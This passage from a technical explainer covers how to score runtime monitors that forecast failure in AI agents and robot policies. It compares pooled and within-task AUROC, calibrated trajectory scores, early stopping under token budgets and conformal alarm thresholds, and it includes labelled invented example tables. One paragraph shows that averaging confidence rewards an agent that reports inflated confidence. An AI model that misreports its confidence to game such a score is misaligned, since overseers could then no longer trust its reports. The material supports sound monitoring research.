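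The models scored almost the same on ranking measures. One such measure, the C-index, is a relative of AUROC that checks whether cases with earlier events got higher risks. Tuning the loss that included the ranking term to maximise the C-index improved it by a median of 0.0018 but worsened the Brier score by 0.0117. The study used only features known at the start, so its results may not carry over to forecasts that change during an episode.

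### Scoring forecasts along a whole run

A landmark model needs a score at each landmark because pooling the rows gives the most weight to the early landmarks. Of the 2,280 rows in the earlier 20-step example, 44% come from step 0 and 21% from step 20. A model could forecast badly at step 20 and still have a good pooled score.

Some evaluators instead reduce the confidences reported during a run to one number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the last, average or lowest confidence in a run. Averaging can reward misreported confidence. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% at the first step and 70% at the second. If it reports these values, the average is 60%, but if it reports 90% at the second step, the average is 70% and the expected Brier score is better.

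In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey avoid this by scoring the forecast at every step against the final outcome and adding the scores with positive weights. They call the result the trajectory proper score. The best sequence of forecasts gives the true probability of eventual success at each step, conditional on the history so far.

Their default weights emphasise early steps, which causes a problem when runs differ in length. The first step gets a weight of 2/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the final length, so its weight is 0.4 in a four-step run and 0.2 in a nine-step run. Suppose half the runs succeed at step 4 and half fail at step 9. The true chance of success at the first step is 50%, but a forecast of 67% gets the best expected score because each success counts twice as much as a failure. The proof holds only for weights fixed in advance.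 Weights based on the step number or a known budget would avoid the problem.

A ranking measure may not detect a large improvement in a forecast's probabilities. In the main experiment by Raghu and colleagues, a language model stated its confidence during 201 customer-service runs, usually at 90%, 95% or 100%. Rescaling these confidences to match observed success rates changed the AUROC, which measures ranking, by 0.010, but improved the log version of the trajectory score by 5.67. That improvement is large partly because log scores heavily penalize near-certain mistakes. Even after rescaling, the forecasts were only 0.008 better than forecasting the overall success rate for every run.

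The researchers also tested how runs that hit their step limit affect the score. On WebShop, they excluded 192 of the 500 runs because these ended in unreadable output, and 145 of the remaining 308 reached the limit. Counting those 145 as failures raised the average score, where higher is better, from −0.816 to −0.657. The score rose because the monitor's confidence was low, which matched the added failures, and not because the forecasts were any better. The monitor's confidence was nearly the same for runs that finished and runs that hit the limit, even though runs that hit the limit were three times as long.

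Counting those runs as failures is right only if the deployed agent has the same limit. Otherwise, the paper's exact method weights the two possible outcomes by the chance of success from the point where the run stopped. Evaluators can estimate this chance by continuing the run from there many times.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Proper scores do not show whether a monitor has detected a failing run or only recognised a hard task, because knowing the task also improves a forecast. EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues studied this problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026), using collections of runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times.

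| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Task–model pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 1 | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 | 134 | 6,834 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 2 | 500 | 10,000 | 41% and 35% |

The study illustrates the problem with two coding tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and 90% to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties because both runs come from the same task and so have the same predicted risk. The AUROC within each task is therefore 0.500.

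Most benchmarks have far more than two tasks. In the four main collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC came from different tasks or different models. In customer-service benchmarks, up to 0.16% of pairs came from the same task and model. These shares mostly reflect the size of the benchmarks. With 500 equally difficult tasks, only 0.2% of pairs would share a task, and a monitor that detected every failing run would still have a pooled AUROC of 1. The pooled AUROC therefore cannot establish whether a monitor can tell failing runs from successful runs of the same task, and the evidence for that comes from comparisons within tasks.

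For the SWE-agent runs, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues calculated both figures for a predictor based on the first few turns.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate on the task, and nothing from the current run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

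Other early monitors also had within-task AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.55. A rebuilt version of one published monitor matched the original's reported result on complete runs but had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. Probes of internal activations averaged 0.509 and 0.513 for the two models tested. For one of these models, the data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weak signal of 0.53.

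The same pattern appears in the Brier scores. On LiveClawBench, forecasts based on the model's failure rate in its other attempts at the task scored 0.103, compared with 0.211 for forecasts based on features of the complete current run. Combining the two also gave 0.103. A forecast from the task alone is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than the overall failure rate.

### When is stopping a run better than choosing another task?

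EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, aiming to solve as many different tasks as possible. One policy chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token. With one of the models and a budget of 2 million tokens, it solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for trying the tasks in turn and 173 for a policy given the true success rates.

Stopping runs early did not help. With the other model, a policy that took tasks in turn and stopped runs the monitor predicted would fail solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the policy that chose tasks. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy changed the number of tasks solved by −4.2 to −0.6, with intervals that included zero. In simulations, early stopping helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect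 monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds apply to an operator who can leave a task and work on another, which isn't an option for someone who needs one particular task done. The researchers also gave the policy generous information. It had each task's average token cost from all the recorded runs, and difficulty estimates from another model's attempts at the same tasks, whose cost did not count towards the budget. When the researchers used estimates from less similar agents on SWE-rebench, the policy solved fewer tasks than with no prior estimates.

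### Why other studies found strong early signals

The early-abort study by Ruan and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since one of its probes had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. But the probe may have learned which kinds of task are hard, even though the researchers kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. The token savings can be real even if this explains the whole signal, but an operator could then get much of the benefit by not starting the hard kinds of task.

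Differences between the agents may explain the rest. Ruan and colleagues tested only small models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This is only an association, because there are just 17 models and they differ in many ways.

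The point in the run at which a forecast is made also matters. Among SWE-agent runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. One round makes up more of an episode limited to 10 or 20 rounds than of a long coding run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also discuss FailFast–RestartSmart, a monitor whose developers report token savings of 15% to 20% on coding tasks. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, and its training includes successful and failed runs of the same task.

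As described earlier, measuring progress as a fraction of a run's final length is a problem, and it also inflates some early results. The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 when scored 25% of the way through a run, but 0.566 when scored at a fixed turn with a similar amount of history. Final run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to calculate within-task AUROC for the early-abort probes at each round. If it stayed near 0.86, there would be a strong early signal about the run itself, at least on short tasks with small models. If it fell to about 0.5, the probes would be detecting task difficulty.

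### Scoring alarms

A good forecast can still produce poor alarms if the threshold is wrong, as in the critic experiment. Alarms therefore need their own scores, and false alarms should be counted per run rather than per check. If a monitor checks a successful run 30 times and each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the run has a 45% chance of at least one.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) sets thresholds for the whole run. Its monitor measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. It adds up each measure over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time.

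The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to limit the error rate on new ones. Suppose an engineer has 19 successful runs and records the largest amount by which each exceeded the normal level for that point in a run. If the threshold at each point is the normal level plus the largest of the 19 amounts, a new successful run from the same conditions has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever crossing it. The normal level has to come from other runs, so Römer and colleagues split their successful runs into two groups. Their thresholds vary over time because the measures tend to be lowest at the start. Requiring both measures to exceed their thresholds cannot raise the false-alarm rate above the limit for either one.

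This limit no longer holds if conditions change, for example when a robot moves to a room with different lighting. It also covers only the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, so most alarms can still be false. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. Finally, the method does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, because it sets the thresholds from successful runs alone.

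Detection should count only if the alarm leaves enough time to respond. Reporting the average time of detection instead can favour a useless monitor.

| Invented monitor | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures caught at least five steps ahead | Average step of the alarm in caught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at step 1 of every run | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Fires only on a few obvious cases | 1% | 4% | 3 |
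| Fires when the risk rises | 5% | 60% | 14 |

Ranking by the average puts the most useful monitor last. The monitor that always fires ranks first, and the one that catches 4% of failures ranks second because its average leaves out the failures it missed. A fair comparison sets every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, measured over whole runs, and then counts the failures each one catches before the deadline.

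Accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the share of test runs that fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement between several versions of a robot policy and reports an overall detection accuracy 8 percentage points above existing methods. Such a gain is hard to interpret without the failure rate and the rates of false alarms and missed failures, since a monitor that never fires has an accuracy of about 75% in the invented log.

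### What to report

A report on failure forecasts should include:

- the target, with its event, clock, horizon and treatment of other endings
- the number of episodes with each ending, and how many records broke off and why
- the number still running at each forecast time, and the number that then failed within the horizon
- the primary score with an interval, calculated by resampling whole tasks
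- the same score for a forecast from the step number alone and, where possible, from the task alone
- calibration at each forecast time
- within-task AUROC and the number of tasks with both outcomes, or a statement that no task ran more than once
- for alarms, the false-alarm rate over whole runs and the share of failures caught before the deadline
- every change to the plan, with its date and reason

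The example below applies this list to the invented log and the specification from the previous section. The monitor and its results are also invented. The monitor assigns every running episode a high or low risk of failing within ten steps.

| Forecast after step | Still running | Failed within ten steps | High forecasts: risk given, then result | Low forecasts: risk given, then result | Brier score | Brier score from step number alone |
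|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 80 | 30%, 48 of 160 failed | 5%, 32 of 640 failed | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 480 | 72 | 35%, 42 of 120 failed | 8%, 30 of 360 failed | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| 30 | 240 | 48 | 45%, 28 of 80 failed | 12%, 20 of 160 failed | 0.152 | 0.160 |

A results paragraph could then read:

> The target was failure within the next ten steps without outside help, forecast after steps 10, 20 and 30 for episodes still running. Other endings counted as not failing. Of 1,000 episodes, 250 failed, 630 succeeded and 120 exhausted the 40-step budget, which also applies in deployment. There were no safe stops or censored records. The Brier score averaged over the three forecast times was 0.115 (95% interval 0.103 to 0.128), which is 0.010 (0.003 to 0.017) lower than forecasting from the step number alone. Forecasts were well calibrated after steps 10 and 20, but the high forecasts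 after step 30 were too high, at 45% when 35% of those episodes failed. Of the 200 episodes that failed after step 10, 118 had a high last forecast. Of the 480 successful episodes still running after step 10, 126 had at least one high forecast. Each task ran once, so we could not compute a within-task AUROC from these data. In a separate set of 60 tasks with ten runs each, 24 tasks had both outcomes, and the within-task AUROC at step 20 was 0.55 (0.45 to 0.65). This is too imprecise to show whether the monitor detects failing runs or only hard tasks. We changed the plan once, on 3 March, before opening the test tasks, by moving the first forecast from step 5 to step 10 because few agents had run any tests by step 5.
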